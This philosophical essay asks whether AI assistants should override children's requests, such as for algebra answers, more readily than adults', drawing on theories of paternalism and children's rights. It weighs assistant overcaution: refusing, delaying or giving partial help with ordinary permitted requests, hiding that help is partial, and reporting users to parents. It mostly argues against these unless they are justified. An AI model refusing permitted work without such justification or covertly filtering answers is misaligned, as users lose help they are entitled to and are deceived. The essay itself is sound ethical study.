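# Should AI Assistants Override Children's Requests More Readily Than Adults'?

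## What it means for an assistant to override a request

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer requests typed in ordinary language, including for help with schoolwork. The companies that build them write rules for requests that may not be good for the user. An override is any response that replaces or withholds what the user asked for, or acts against the user's wishes, for the user's own good. Whether an assistant should override children more readily than adults is partly a question of product design, but it also draws on much older arguments about when parents, doctors and governments may interfere with people for their benefit.

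Suppose three people each type "just give me the answers to these ten algebra problems." One is 9 and has a worksheet of missing-number puzzles, another is 15 and has homework due in the morning, and the third is 35 and takes an evening class after work. The assistant cannot tell their ages from the message. It could give the ten answers, walk the user through the first problem, or decline. Many people will feel that the 35-year-old should simply get the answers and that the 9-year-old perhaps should not. It is harder to say why, since the 35-year-old may understand algebra no better than the 15-year-old and may lose just as much by copying.

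### Paternalism, soft and hard

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. John Stuart Mill made the classic objection to it in *On Liberty* (1859), where he held that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant." Others may reason with him, persuade him or plead with him, but not force him. Mill limited this doctrine to people "in the maturity of their faculties" and expressly excluded children and anyone below the legal age of adulthood. On Mill's terms, the evening student has a claim against paternalism that the two younger users lack.

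The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets three conditions for paternalism. An act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, if that person has not consented, and if the only reason for it is a belief that it will serve that person's welfare, interests or values. Omissions matter here because assistants usually override a request by withholding something.

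It is unclear whether withholding an answer interferes with anyone's liberty. Dworkin concedes that interference with liberty is the trickiest of his conditions for paternalism, and gives the case of a father who doubts one child's sense with money and so leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to name the liberty lost. A user has no obvious claim to algebra answers either, and can use a calculator instead. Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, uses a broader concept, on which paternalism is an effort to influence someone's options out of concern that the person will otherwise choose badly. It covers cajoling and rewards, such as dessert for a child who finishes the vegetables. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* similarly counts interference with a person's decision-making as well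 as with their actions. The broader concept suits assistants better, since a chatbot can rarely force anyone to act, and a definition based on force would exempt almost all of its conduct from criticism. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, also point out that people who come to rely on an AI system for important tasks are especially vulnerable to its faults, so the loss from a withheld answer can be larger than it looks.

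Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice is not sufficiently informed, voluntary or competent, while hard paternalism permits it even when the choice is all three. The usual illustration comes from the last chapter of Mill's *On Liberty*, in which an officer sees a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him. Mill argued that the officer may seize him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn him and let him decide, unless he is "a child, or delirious," or too agitated to reflect. Soft paternalists agree, but hard paternalists would sometimes hold the man back even after he had understood the warning.

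Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, developed the bridge case into a general standard. Voluntariness comes in degrees, and misinformation, excitement, alcohol and immature reasoning all reduce it. The state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. The test is whether the choice is really the person's own, not whether it is wise. Feinberg imagines a patient who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient wrongly believes the drug is harmless, refusing it protects him from his own ignorance. If he knows the risk and judges the pleasure worth it, Feinberg thinks the state can hardly overrule him, unless the danger is so extreme that it casts doubt on whether he is choosing freely. In the terms Arneson uses in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*,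 this position rejects hard paternalism because it holds that a voluntarily accepted risk to oneself is never a good reason for a criminal ban.

The same distinction applies to the evening student's request. If the student believes that copying will prepare them for the exam, they have made a factual mistake, which the assistant could correct in one sentence. But if they need the completed sheet for a certificate and do not care about algebra, they have made a choice that only a hard paternalist would override.

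Feinberg adds that even substantially nonvoluntary choices deserve protection unless there is good reason to think them dangerous, so no one should stop a child or a drunk from walking home along a safe street. The case for an override therefore requires some evidence that getting the answers would do harm, in addition to the 9-year-old's immaturity.

### Refusals that have other reasons

Many refusals are not paternalistic. If the 15-year-old asks for help getting into a classmate's account, a refusal protects the classmate, and the 35-year-old should get the same refusal. If a college supplies the assistant and the instructor has banned worked solutions until Thursday's deadline, an assistant that refuses to provide them is enforcing the instructor's rule. A company may also withhold something because a law requires it to.

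In practice these motives mix. Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism* describes how the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld a law requiring motorcycle helmets on the ground that injured riders might become public charges. Dworkin thought the reasoning dubious, and a company could similarly present a protective refusal as a matter of fairness or compliance. One practical check is to set aside the user's own good and see whether the remaining reasons still support the refusal. They would if an instructor banned solutions to keep grades fair, but not if the instructor banned them because he or she thinks students ought to struggle. In the second case, the paternalism begins with the instructor, and the assistant carries it out.

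### Capacity

Soft paternalism depends on a judgment about competence. The most developed concept for making that judgment is capacity, which comes from medicine and means the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* lists four abilities that most theorists require: expressing a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating that those facts apply to oneself, and reasoning with them. A 9-year-old can express a choice but may fail at appreciation, for example by repeating that copying is not practice without really believing that copying will make next month's test harder.

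Capacity can change within a day. Medication may confuse a patient for some hours after a dose but leave them fully able to decide before the next one. Capacity can also depend on the decision, since a patient may be able to make a simple one but not a complicated one. Children's capacity varies similarly. Schroeder recounts that his children could choose their own pajamas at two, but still had trouble choosing when they were older if one was jealous of the color the other was wearing. A 15-year-old who asks for the answers may likewise be better able to decide at four in the afternoon than at midnight.

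Age is thus only evidence of capacity, and intelligence is also a poor substitute for it. Clinicians once relied on the mini-mental state examination, in which patients say where they are and count back from 100 in sevens, but experts now consider it too general to determine whether a patient can make a particular treatment decision. Similarly, a gifted 9-year-old might be able to solve all ten problems but still judge badly whether to skip them.

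Legal status differs from capacity, which concerns one decision at a time. In some areas of law, a court can find a person incompetent to manage their affairs, which removes their authority over a wide range of decisions. A 15-year-old who is too young to vote may still have the capacity to make a decision about homework. An unpopular choice does not show a lack of capacity either. Clinicians accept that a patient can reject medical advice and still have capacity, and by the same reasoning a company cannot treat "just give me the answers" as proof that the user is unfit to ask for them.

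### Forms of override, from mildest to strongest

The mildest override is a caution, in which the assistant gives all ten answers and adds that copying them will not prepare the user for a test. Mill saw no violation of liberty in a label on a bottle of poison, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what is in it, and in his essay Dworkin excludes truth-in-advertising laws from paternalism on similar grounds. The caution counts as an override in the algebra case only because the user wrote "just," which limited the request to the answers. It takes a few seconds to read and becomes irritating if it appears every evening.

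An assistant can also change the default and leave an opt-out, by opening with guided steps and telling the user that the answers are available on request. This resembles what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler call a nudge, which changes how options appear without removing any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism notes that automatic enrollment in pension plans increases savings rates even though employees can easily leave. An attentive user who wants the answers only has to send one extra message. But defaults are effective largely because people leave them in place, so some users will sit through a lesson they would not have chosen.

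A delay holds the answers back until the user has, say, waited ten minutes or attempted one problem. Dworkin defends enforced waiting periods for irreversible decisions that people often make in great distress, above all suicide, arguing that rational people would agree to them in advance. Asking for ten algebra answers is not that kind of decision. A short pause to ask what the answers are for is easier to defend, because it serves the same purpose as Mill's officer stopping someone at an unsafe bridge. Any delay takes time, which matters more to some users than to others. If the work is due at nine o'clock, withholding the answers until half past has the same effect as refusing.

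An assistant giving partial help might solve two of ten problems and offer hints for the other eight. The user gets less than they asked for and has to do more of the work. They are worse off still if the assistant conceals what it is doing. London and Heidari consider it a form of deception to filter the information available to people in order to steer their choices. A user who thinks hints are the best the assistant can do has no reason to object or look elsewhere.

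An assistant that refuses a request withholds all of its help, and how much that hurts depends on what other help the user has. Mill observed that when a tax raises the price of alcohol, it amounts to a prohibition for those who cannot pay the higher price. Similarly, a refusal that is a minor nuisance to a student with a private tutor is a serious loss to one who has no other help. A refusal can also be insulting. Schroeder writes that being treated like a child offends people's dignity, and often the dignity of children too.

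Telling a third party is the strongest form of override, even though the assistant may have supplied all ten answers first. The user loses privacy and control over what happens next, and a parent or teacher can't unlearn what they read in the message. London and Heidari describe someone who worries about an older relative and buys a system that monitors the relative and reports back. If the relative values privacy above safety, the system serves the buyer's idea of a good life rather than the relative's.

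This ordering is only approximate. Giving a user a partial answer without saying so may wrong them more than openly refusing. Consent also matters. If the 35-year-old told the assistant on Sunday to withhold answers on weeknights, a refusal on Tuesday goes against their present wish but honors their earlier one. Dworkin gives the example of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. London and Heidari give a modern example of software that people install to stop themselves from sending messages while drunk.

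For people who have made no such arrangement, Dworkin proposes that governments use the least restrictive means that will achieve the purpose, and this rule is easy to apply to assistants. London and Heidari set out four conditions for overriding a competent adult. The intervener must know what the person would choose if well informed, the person must be unaware of some relevant fact, there must be no way to inform them in the circumstances, and the burden imposed must not outweigh the harm avoided. A text assistant will seldom meet the third condition, because it can nearly always type the missing fact. With the evening student, it can therefore usually go no further than a caution. A 9-year-old may read the same caution without understanding it, which leaves more room for stronger forms of override.

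### Three ways to make overrides depend on the person

A capacity gradient is a rule that makes overrides easier to justify the less capable the user is of making the decision. Mill, as Dworkin reports his position, held a simple two-level version in which opponents of paternalism bear the burden of proof when the person is a child, and its supporters bear it when the person is an adult of sound mind. A company can build a gradient into an assistant in at least three ways.

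One approach is a fixed age line, where users below a certain age get guided steps and everyone else gets answers. OpenAI draws such a line in ChatGPT with its protections for users under 18. The rule is predictable and easy to apply, but it gives the wrong kind of help to people whose capacity is not typical for their age. Schroeder's doubts about sharp distinctions between children and adults have some force here. Development is gradual, and it is hard to find a skill children lack that many competent adults don't also lack.

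Another option is to test each user's capacity for the decision at hand, as English law does when it applies Gillick competence to medical treatment for children under 16. This fits the definition of capacity best. For algebra homework, however, it would mean questioning users about their reasons and judging their replies. This would delay everybody, and a determined 15-year-old would soon learn which answers pass. Assistants do have an advantage over hospitals, which need a yes-or-no verdict because either the patient or someone else must have the final say over treatment. An assistant that is unsure about a user can add a caution or change a default instead.

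The third option is a threshold that rises with the stakes, so users must show more capacity when a mistake would do them more harm. Some medical ethicists argue on this basis that a patient needs greater capacity to refuse a safe, lifesaving treatment than to accept it. Under such a rule, nearly anyone could get ten algebra answers, perhaps even the 9-year-old, but a 15-year-old who wanted a crash diet would have to show much more capacity. The stakes also depend on whether requests are judged singly or together, since a year of copied worksheets could matter a lot even though one matters very little.

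Critics object that ability does not vary with the stakes. The encyclopedia entry on capacity gives the example of a cooking student who makes a perfect omelet nine times out of ten. The odds are the same whether a failure means scrambled eggs for breakfast or a lost place at chef school. Defenders reply that any threshold for capacity already balances freedom against protection, so it is reasonable to balance them differently when more is at risk. This reply is persuasive, but it implies that a rising threshold partly reflects how much error other people will tolerate, not only what the user can do. A rising threshold could also be abused. If a 15-year-old counts as capable when accepting a hint and incapable when insisting on the answers, the company may in effect be testing for agreement.

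## Deciding what justifies treating children differently

If a company gives the 35-year-old ten algebra answers but gives the 15-year-old a lesson instead, it owes the 15-year-old a reason. Philosophers have mostly based that reason on something children lack. *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children* (Gheaus, 2015) traces this view of children as unfinished adults to Aristotle.

### Age as a proxy for competence

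John Locke held that people are born free in the same sense that they are born rational. A newborn can exercise neither capacity, but "age that brings one, brings with it the other too." The legal scholar Michael Freeman likewise argues that people's right to autonomy depends on their capacity to reason, not on their stage of life. Franklin-Hall (2013), in *On Becoming an Adult*, calls this the Standard View. On this view, adults may override children because children reason less well, and age matters only as evidence of how well someone reasons. The philosopher David Archard thinks that denying people rights merely because they are young would be as arbitrary as denying them rights because they are short.

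Supporters of the competence view give two reasons why poor reasoning justifies overrides. Some say that people who reason badly choose badly, and so benefit from interference. That would also justify a great deal of interference with adults, who are poor judges of probability and of their own future feelings. Others say that we must defer only to people capable of governing themselves, which young children are not. This protects adults from interference better, provided the standard is low enough for nearly all of them to meet.

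But most teenagers meet this standard too. The psychologist David Moshman, whom Franklin-Hall quotes, knew of no form or level of knowledge that is routine among adults but rare among adolescents. A higher standard, such as requiring people to examine their society's moral conventions critically, would deny independence to many adults as well as teenagers.

Defenders of using age can reply that institutions need simple rules and that age is the best rough guide available. Franklin-Hall answers that liberals would not let a government restrict basic liberties by race, sex or class based on such a weak correlation, and that parents hardly need a rough guide to their own children. A company knows much less about a child than a parent does, and often has only the message to go on, so it has a better excuse for relying on age. That excuse weakens as the conversation continues. If a 15-year-old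 explains that they have already solved forty similar problems this week, that is more directly relevant evidence than their date of birth, although the assistant cannot check it.

### Stages of life

Franklin-Hall thinks the competence view also creates a problem for education. Liberals want a low threshold of competence for adult independence, so that almost nobody is excluded, but they want schools to achieve far more than that minimum. Teenagers pass the threshold years before their education is complete. If competence alone ended adult authority, parents and schools would have to give it up before they had finished educating them.

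To avoid this result, Franklin-Hall distinguishes control over one's present choices from "life authorship," or control over the larger shape of one's life, including work, family and values. Restricting a 40-year-old's choices interrupts a life the person is already leading. Most teenagers have not yet taken on adult roles, and everyone knows they will gain full authority over their lives within a few years. A restriction therefore delays their control without denying that they are entitled to it. On this account, a person's stage of life matters in its own right, so a parent can be right to treat a 16-year-old more paternalistically than a 22-year-old even if the 16-year-old is more mature.

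Franklin-Hall limits this interference in several ways. It must be sincerely meant to benefit the young person, and adults must have reason to expect that it will. They should not interfere when the young person would benefit most from making the decision alone, even if the only benefit is learning from a mistake. Teenagers have rights of conscience as soon as they hold real convictions. Restrictions must also leave the future adult an adequate range of options, which is Franklin-Hall's version of the child's claim to an open future. Parents may therefore stop a teenager from quitting school for a music career, but nobody may force a teenager to carry a pregnancy to term. A competent teenager who does not have long to live should be treated as an adult sooner than others, because they are no longer at the beginning of their life.

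Franklin-Hall offers no data for two claims about teenagers on which the argument depends. One is that they benefit from some adult authority even after they become minimally competent, a claim Franklin-Hall bases on the "accumulated wisdom of our practices." The other is that they do not generally find restrictions demeaning when adults apply them sincerely and judiciously. The argument works best for restrictions that prepare someone for adult life. Walking a 15-year-old through an algebra problem might do that, but an unexplained refusal at eleven at night probably would not.

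### Choices that are not yet the child's own

The philosopher Tamar Schapiro looks to the child's will for what justifies different treatment. According to *What is a child?* (Schapiro, 1999), to treat people like children is to treat their choices as not quite their own to make. Her later paper, *Childhood and Personhood*, separates two arguments for doing so. The proficiency argument is that children make bad choices. The attributability argument is that they cannot yet make choices that are fully their own, whether good or bad.

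Schapiro thinks only the attributability argument can persuade a strict anti-paternalist such as Howard Cohen, who believes children should have the same rights as adults. Cohen accepts that children deliberate poorly, but points out that adults who are bad with money or contracts hire advisers and remain free to ignore them. He argues that children should have advisers on the same terms. Anyone who wants to justify imposing help on a child has to explain why the child's "no" carries less authority than an adult's.

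Schapiro begins with a friend in a severe depression who decides to quit a job she normally enjoys. It may be acceptable to drive her somewhere other than work that morning, because the illness has taken over her deliberation and the decision does not really express her will. Schapiro suggests that children are in a similar position because they have not yet become themselves. Following Kant, she describes growing up as learning to step back from one's impulses and accept or reject them from a settled point of view. Until children can do this, they cause their actions without fully being their authors. Adults should therefore take children's wishes into account but need not treat them as final.

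Skill still matters when adults decide whether a teenager may drive, because it affects the risk of a crash. But in Schapiro's view, adults are entitled to make that decision only because the teenager's will is still forming. They must use this authority to serve children's interests, including their interest in learning to govern themselves. They must also, as far as possible, give principled reasons for their restrictions, even if the child cannot yet understand those reasons.

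This account probably doesn't cover most 15-year-olds. Schapiro says that adolescents are characteristically searching for themselves, but Schroeder replies that many people in their twenties are too, as are technology executives having midlife crises. Franklin-Hall asks how desires can be alien to a child who has not yet formed a self. A 15-year-old who has wanted to be a carpenter for three years and finds algebra dull already seems to be speaking in their own voice.

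### One standard for both groups

In *Paternalism towards Children*, Grill (2018) argues that overriding a child needs the same kind of justification as overriding an adult, instead of looking for a line that divides the two. From about the age of seven, Grill argues, most children have a will that works much as an adult's does, although it is often more short-sighted. Interference is justified more often for children, partly because they are less prudent and so gain more from it, and partly because it does them less harm. They have fewer long-term plans to disrupt, are more used to direction and suffer less stigma from it. Grill acknowledges that the lower stigma is connected to how people already see children. A company should therefore give it little weight, or it would be using the habit of overruling children as a reason to continue.

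Grill also rejects the common claim that paternalism toward children is always soft. Feinberg thought that fatigue, neurosis and extreme time pressure could each make a choice involuntary, and Grill suspects that these affect adults more than children. Feinberg's standard also compares people with their own normal state, so a child's ordinary impulsiveness does not make a choice involuntary. By this test, the 35-year-old who is exhausted after a shift may be choosing less voluntarily than a well-rested 9-year-old.

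Grill's principle is hard to fault but demanding to apply. It requires estimating the benefits and drawbacks of interfering in each case, and a company has to do this for large groups of people it has never met.

### Godwin's argument against childhood as a justification

Godwin (2020), in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, attacks the belief that being a child can by itself make paternalism easier to justify. Godwin uses "paternalism" narrowly, for force or coercion meant to benefit the person coerced, and leaves infants out of the discussion. The argument runs roughly as follows:

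1. Coercing people for their own good is justified only if it leaves them better off, counting the coercion itself as a cost.
2. A person's abilities affect this calculation because someone who would reach the good result without coercion gains nothing from it.
3. The relevant abilities are therefore those that matter in the particular situation. Being good with money does not help anyone keep to a diet.
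4. In some situations, a particular adult and a particular child lack the same relevant ability.
5. The adult's other abilities cannot then explain why others may coerce the child but not the adult.

Godwin concludes that differences in ability explain why paternalism is justified more often for children, but not why the standard for justifying it should be lower for them. She illustrates this with two patients, aged 12 and 42, who have identical foot infections. Each has a 50 percent chance of survival with antibiotics and a 99 percent chance with amputation. Both understand the odds and would rather risk death than lose the foot. If the doctor defers only to the 42-year-old, the 12-year-old can fairly ask what the older patient did better.

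One reply is that children have failings that affect nearly all their decisions, such as an inability to imagine their own future. Godwin cites an experiment by the psychologists Cristina Atance and Andrew Meltzoff, who described future situations to young children and asked which items they would need. In the experiment, 74 percent of 3-year-olds, 91 percent of 4-year-olds and 97 percent of 5-year-olds chose correctly. Older children may still plan less well than adults, but the difference is one of degree, and many adults plan badly too.

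Schapiro would reject the premise that the two patients are alike because, in her view, only the adult's choice is fully the patient's own. Godwin replies that no plausible standard for this separates children from adults. In a 20-year study of moral development, fewer than 10 percent of participants ever met the standard of reasoning from independent principles, while even the youngest met the standard of giving reasons for a moral judgment. Schapiro could answer that she is justifying a general practice, which does not have to be right in every case, but she would still need a reason for drawing the line at 18.

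Other replies are weaker. Parents have special duties to their children, but these show at most who should act paternalistically, not when. Children who die lose more years of life, but if that explained the difference, concern for people's welfare would decline steadily with age. In practice, it drops sharply when they become adults.

Franklin-Hall's theory provides a better reply, because under it something other than a difference in ability could justify different treatment. The doctor could tell the 12-year-old that people at the start of life must meet a higher standard for a few years, and that an amputation would still leave a wide range of possible lives. That may not satisfy the patient, since the loss of a foot is permanent. The reply is more convincing for temporary restrictions such as a homework rule.

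Godwin's definition is narrow, so the argument does not directly apply to guided steps that a user can skip, and an ordinary refusal is not clearly coercion either. But the reasoning about unnecessary harm still applies. If one sentence about next month's test would persuade the 15-year-old to practice, withholding the answers would only add frustration. Godwin suspects that paternalism harms people mainly through the humiliation and anguish of having their will overridden, and children can feel both.

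### Four articles of the UN Convention

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, gives everyone under 18 rights that can conflict. Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration. Article 5 requires parents' guidance to fit the child's evolving capacities. Article 12 lets children express views on matters that affect them and requires adults to give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. Article 17 covers access to information from diverse sources and encourages guidelines to protect children from harmful material.

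The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explains how these rights fit together in its general comments. *General comment No. 20 (2016)*, on adolescents, states that as a child learns more, parents should move from direction to reminders, and eventually to an exchange between equals. Best interests and the right to be heard are connected because adults must consider a child's views when they decide what is best for the child. A child's competence may develop at different paces in different fields, and the level of risk matters too. The committee notes that people often wrongly treat adolescents as incompetent, but it accepts different treatment if the criteria are reasonable and objective and the aim is legitimate.

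The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25 (2021)* applies the Convention on the Rights of the Child to digital services, including artificial intelligence. The committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries while preparing it. It asks governments to ensure that companies offer services suited to children's evolving capacities and consider children's views when designing products. Under the general comment, filters should block only harmful material, and any restriction on a child's freedom to seek information must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Children should also be told the reasons for a restriction in language they can understand.

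Ten algebra answers are hardly harmful, so the Convention gives little support for blocking them. It does allow guided steps with a short explanation and an easy way to skip them. One passage seems stricter, since under it governments should ensure that nobody uses automated systems "to affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions." This is probably aimed at hidden steering, because it appears under freedom of thought, next to a warning about manipulation. A literal reading would also rule out all tutoring software.

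The Convention thus combines a fixed age limit with recognition that children's capacities grow as they develop. 5Rights Foundation's *UNCRC General comment No. 25 Fifth Anniversary Joint Letter* (2026) urges governments to apply both principles by protecting every person under 18 while recognizing children's evolving capacities. A 17-year-old keeps all of the Convention's protections but should have far more say than a 9-year-old.

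### Whether an assistant has any authority over a child

Most of these accounts are about parents, teachers or governments. A company that sells an assistant is none of these, even if its policy is good for children.

Schroeder thinks the right to act paternalistically comes from a relationship in which one person influences another, expects to keep doing so for a long time, and is committed to it. Parents have the most of this authority, and grandparents, teachers and coaches have some within narrower limits. Schroeder describes how his seven-year-old daughter proposed that they write a book together. He kept her working on it with later bedtimes and some pressure, until she began pressing him to find the time. He calls such interventions a kind of bet on who the child will become. An assistant may influence a child every day for years, but the company that makes it has made no comparable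 commitment to that child and may discontinue the product.

Schapiro's account leaves slightly more room for authority over children who use an assistant. In her view, authority over children belongs first to adults as a class, who must then divide it among themselves. Only people who can act on their own principles may exercise it, so any authority here would belong to the employees who write the rules, and the assistant would merely apply them. It is also unclear why other adults would have given those employees a share. Franklin-Hall assigns the work of preparing children for adulthood to families and schools. Article 5 of the Convention concerns parental guidance, and General comment No. 25 says that businesses should respect children's rights.

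A parent or school can, however, delegate authority to a company. A parent may turn on a setting that withholds answers, or a school may supply an assistant that offers only hints. They cannot delegate more authority than they have, so a parent who should by now be giving a 15-year-old reminders cannot properly use the assistant to impose strict control.

Without such an arrangement, a company is still free to decide what to offer, as any provider is. A publisher may sell a textbook without the answer key without claiming parental authority. This freedom covers offering guided steps and honestly refusing requests, but not deceiving users about what the assistant can do or reporting their conversations to their parents. In an emergency, a company may intervene without special authority, just as any passerby may pull a child out of traffic. The stronger the override, the more a company needs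 either real authority or an urgent danger to justify it.

### Verdicts on the three algebra users

Suppose the 15-year-old and the 35-year-old both tell the assistant that they know copying will teach them nothing but want the answers anyway. The 9-year-old just wants to finish. The table shows what each view would support if the company is entitled to act and guided steps help people learn.

| View | 9-year-old | 15-year-old | 35-year-old |
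|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Guided steps | Answers, if they reason as well as the adult | Answers |
| Franklin-Hall | Guided steps | Guided steps permissible, even if they reason as well as the adult | Answers |
| Schapiro | Guided steps, with a reason | Guided steps permissible, with a reason | Answers |
| Grill | Guided steps, if the gain exceeds the cost | Same test, harder to pass | Same test, rarely passed |
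| Godwin | Guided steps, if a caution would not work | Same treatment as the adult | Same treatment as the 15-year-old |
| UN Convention | Guided steps, explained simply | A reminder, with more weight on their wishes | Not covered |

The views differ most over the 15-year-old. If competence is all that matters, a 15-year-old who understands what they lose by copying should get the same answers as the adult. Franklin-Hall would allow the assistant to insist on a lesson anyway, because school helps prepare the 15-year-old for a life they have not yet begun to direct. Schapiro would also allow it, but because the 15-year-old's decision is not yet fully their own. Grill would want to know what the lesson is likely to achieve. A tired student with homework due in the morning may learn little from it and lose an hour of sleep.

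On nearly every view, the 35-year-old should get the answers, though some views support this less firmly than others. For Franklin-Hall and Schapiro, the adult's authority settles the matter, even if the company showed that guided steps raise adults' exam scores. Grill would count that evidence and accept that a large enough benefit could in principle justify overriding the adult too.

Agreement is strongest about the 9-year-old, but it depends on the lesson being useful. If the child has already solved twenty similar puzzles correctly and only wants to check the last ten, guided steps would teach nothing new, and none of these views would justify withholding the answers.

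## Deciding when an override protects later choice

Withholding an answer restricts a child's choice now, and some people defend this as a way to protect the child's later choices. A 9-year-old who copies the answers to every worksheet may reach 18 unable to train as an electrician, even though nobody forbade it. The best-known form of this idea is in Feinberg's 1980 essay, *The Child's Right to an Open Future*.

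### Rights held in trust

Feinberg sorted moral rights by who holds them. Adults and children share some, such as the right not to be assaulted, while only adults hold others, such as the right to practice a religion of their choosing. The rights that belong mainly to children include claims to food and shelter, and what Feinberg called rights-in-trust. These resemble adult freedoms, such as choosing a religion or a job, but the child cannot use them yet. Adults must save them until the child is "a fully formed self-determining adult." Feinberg called rights-in-trust, taken together, the right to an open future.

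Someone can violate a child's right years before the child can exercise it. Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, quotes Feinberg's example of a two-month-old who cannot yet walk down a public sidewalk. Anyone who cut off the baby's legs would violate in advance the baby's right to walk there.

Children can also damage their own futures. *Re-defining an Open Future* (Murdoch, 2014) quotes Feinberg's claim that respect for the future adult's autonomy "often requires preventing his free choice now." Murdoch explains that a child's current desires sometimes conflict with the child's interests, so adults cannot protect those interests by always giving children what they want. Feinberg did not extend this argument to adults.

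### The Amish school case

Feinberg applied the idea to *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 US Supreme Court case. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, and three Amish families had kept their children, aged 14 and 15, at home after eighth grade. The Court sided with the parents on grounds of religious freedom. Chief Justice Burger wrote that by insisting on two more years of school, the state would influence or even determine the children's religious future. Feinberg thought this overlooked the reason to intervene, which was to let the children decide their own future later. Justice Douglas also focused on the children in his dissent, warning that a child who missed high school might never get to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer."

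Yet Feinberg did not call the decision mistaken. He agreed with Justice White, who had joined the majority because the difference between eight and ten years of school was minor for the children but possibly crucial to the survival of the Amish sect. In *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, Bandman (2001) finds this position inconsistent with the rest of Feinberg's essay and asks how many teenagers who leave after eighth grade ever go back and finish. The question is fair because Feinberg's concession depends on the answer.

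Yoder is an awkward fit for homework. In that case, adults were closing off a child's options, so the idea of an open future limited adult power. An assistant that withholds answers uses the same idea against the child's own request. The stakes are also much smaller, because if missing two years of school is only a minor loss, ten algebra problems hardly matter. An appeal to the open future must therefore be based on concern about a habit of copying, and an assistant talking to a user for the first time has no evidence of a habit.

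### From an open future to a withheld answer

Applied to the 9-year-old's worksheet, the argument would run roughly as follows:

1. The adult this child will become has a claim to a reasonable range of options.
2. Algebra keeps some important options open.
3. The child cannot yet do this algebra and would learn it by working through the problems.
4. Getting the answers would leave the child worse at algebra.
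5. Withholding the answers would repair that damage, because the child would then do the work.
6. No milder response, such as a caution, would do as well.
7. The benefit to the future adult outweighs the cost to the child now.

The first and last premises are moral claims. The other five are empirical, although the word "important" also involves a judgment about which options matter, and each needs its own evidence. Trials comparing students who practice with and without AI help can show whether ready-made answers damage learning, but finding serious damage would not show that refusing repairs it. A child who is refused may open another app, copy from a friend or hand in a blank sheet. The fifth premise, which is easy to overlook, is therefore quite likely to be false for a flat refusal. It is more plausible for guided steps, which at least give the child a way to start.

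The claim that algebra keeps options open is also stronger for some users than for others. Missing-number puzzles lead into nearly all later mathematics, so a child who never learns to solve them loses a great deal. How much the 15-year-old's ten problems matter depends on the topic and on what the teenager plans to do.

### How open a future has to be

The philosopher Claudia Mills, in *The child's right to an open future?* (2003), questioned whether it is possible, or even desirable, to keep a child's future open. William Galston, a political theorist whom Murdoch discusses, argues that families cannot help shaping children in specific ways. Even a conscientious parent has to choose, because a child who spends an hour on algebra can't spend that hour practicing the violin.

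Millum gives two examples of how much a literal reading would require of parents. Graeme turns down a free baptism for his baby daughter, although a popular local sect admits only people baptized as infants. Shamina takes a good job in another city and moves her son to an adequate school that has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. Each parent has closed off an option or made it much harder to take up, but neither seems to have wronged the child.

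The best reply is to stop demanding every option. In *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future*, Mianna Lotz answers Mills by asking parents to help provide "a range of feasible and valuable options," along with the skills to think critically about them. Basic algebra easily qualifies because so many occupations use it.

But this reply gives up much of the appeal of Feinberg's essay, which seemed to offer a way to derive what children are owed from rights that nearly everyone agrees adults have. Millum points out that once only some options count, we need a separate reason for choosing those options, and we cannot get one from the adult rights. *No right to an open future* (Millum, 2025) goes further and concludes that there is no distinctive right of this kind, only children's interests and other, uncontroversial rights. To justify a refusal, a company that follows Lotz therefore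 has to say which options this skill opens and why they matter, not just that refusing keeps the child's options open.

A related objection is that having as many options as possible is the wrong goal. Feinberg sometimes wrote as if it were the goal, as when he said that education should provide "as many open opportunities as possible." Millum replies that parents would be failing in their duty if they declined to shape a child's moral character so that the child could develop any character. Bandman imagines Henry, whose parents let him roam the streets as soon as he can run. Henry has plenty of liberty and may become a good pickpocket. Bandman would replace the right to an open future with a right to develop, which includes care and enlightenment as well as freedom.

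Feinberg's defenders can accept most of this. Options are valuable because they help people find a life that suits them, and to do that a child needs enough good options and the judgment to choose among them. This means weighing algebra against other pursuits, and a 15-year-old who practices the cello every evening may reasonably settle for a pass in math. An assistant that defended every school subject with equal firmness would again be trying to maximize the child's options.

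### Childhood now, and practice in choosing

The legal scholars Dailey and Rosenbury write that children's lives are more than "way stations on the road to autonomous adulthood." The idea of a trust makes this easy to forget because it treats the child mainly as a future adult. An evening playing outside is good for a 9-year-old even if the child learns nothing useful from it.

One reply is that learning often benefits the child now as well as later. Dailey and Rosenbury themselves want the law to encourage children's curiosity and learning as they grow. A 9-year-old who works out a puzzle may enjoy it and will be less lost in class tomorrow. Those benefits are a good reason to spend ten minutes on guided steps, but hardly two hours.

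The harder objection is that people become autonomous by making choices. LaFollette (1998), in *Circumscribed Autonomy*, argues that adults who want to train children for autonomy must treat them, in some respects, as if they already had it. Feinberg's own account of growing up, in which the child plays "an ever-greater role in the creation of his own life," supports this. Zhao, in *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, warns designers that they may hold back children's development by assuming children have little agency. Withholding answers may teach a 15-year-old algebra but take away practice in deciding how to manage their own work, including the chance to find out what they lose by copying.

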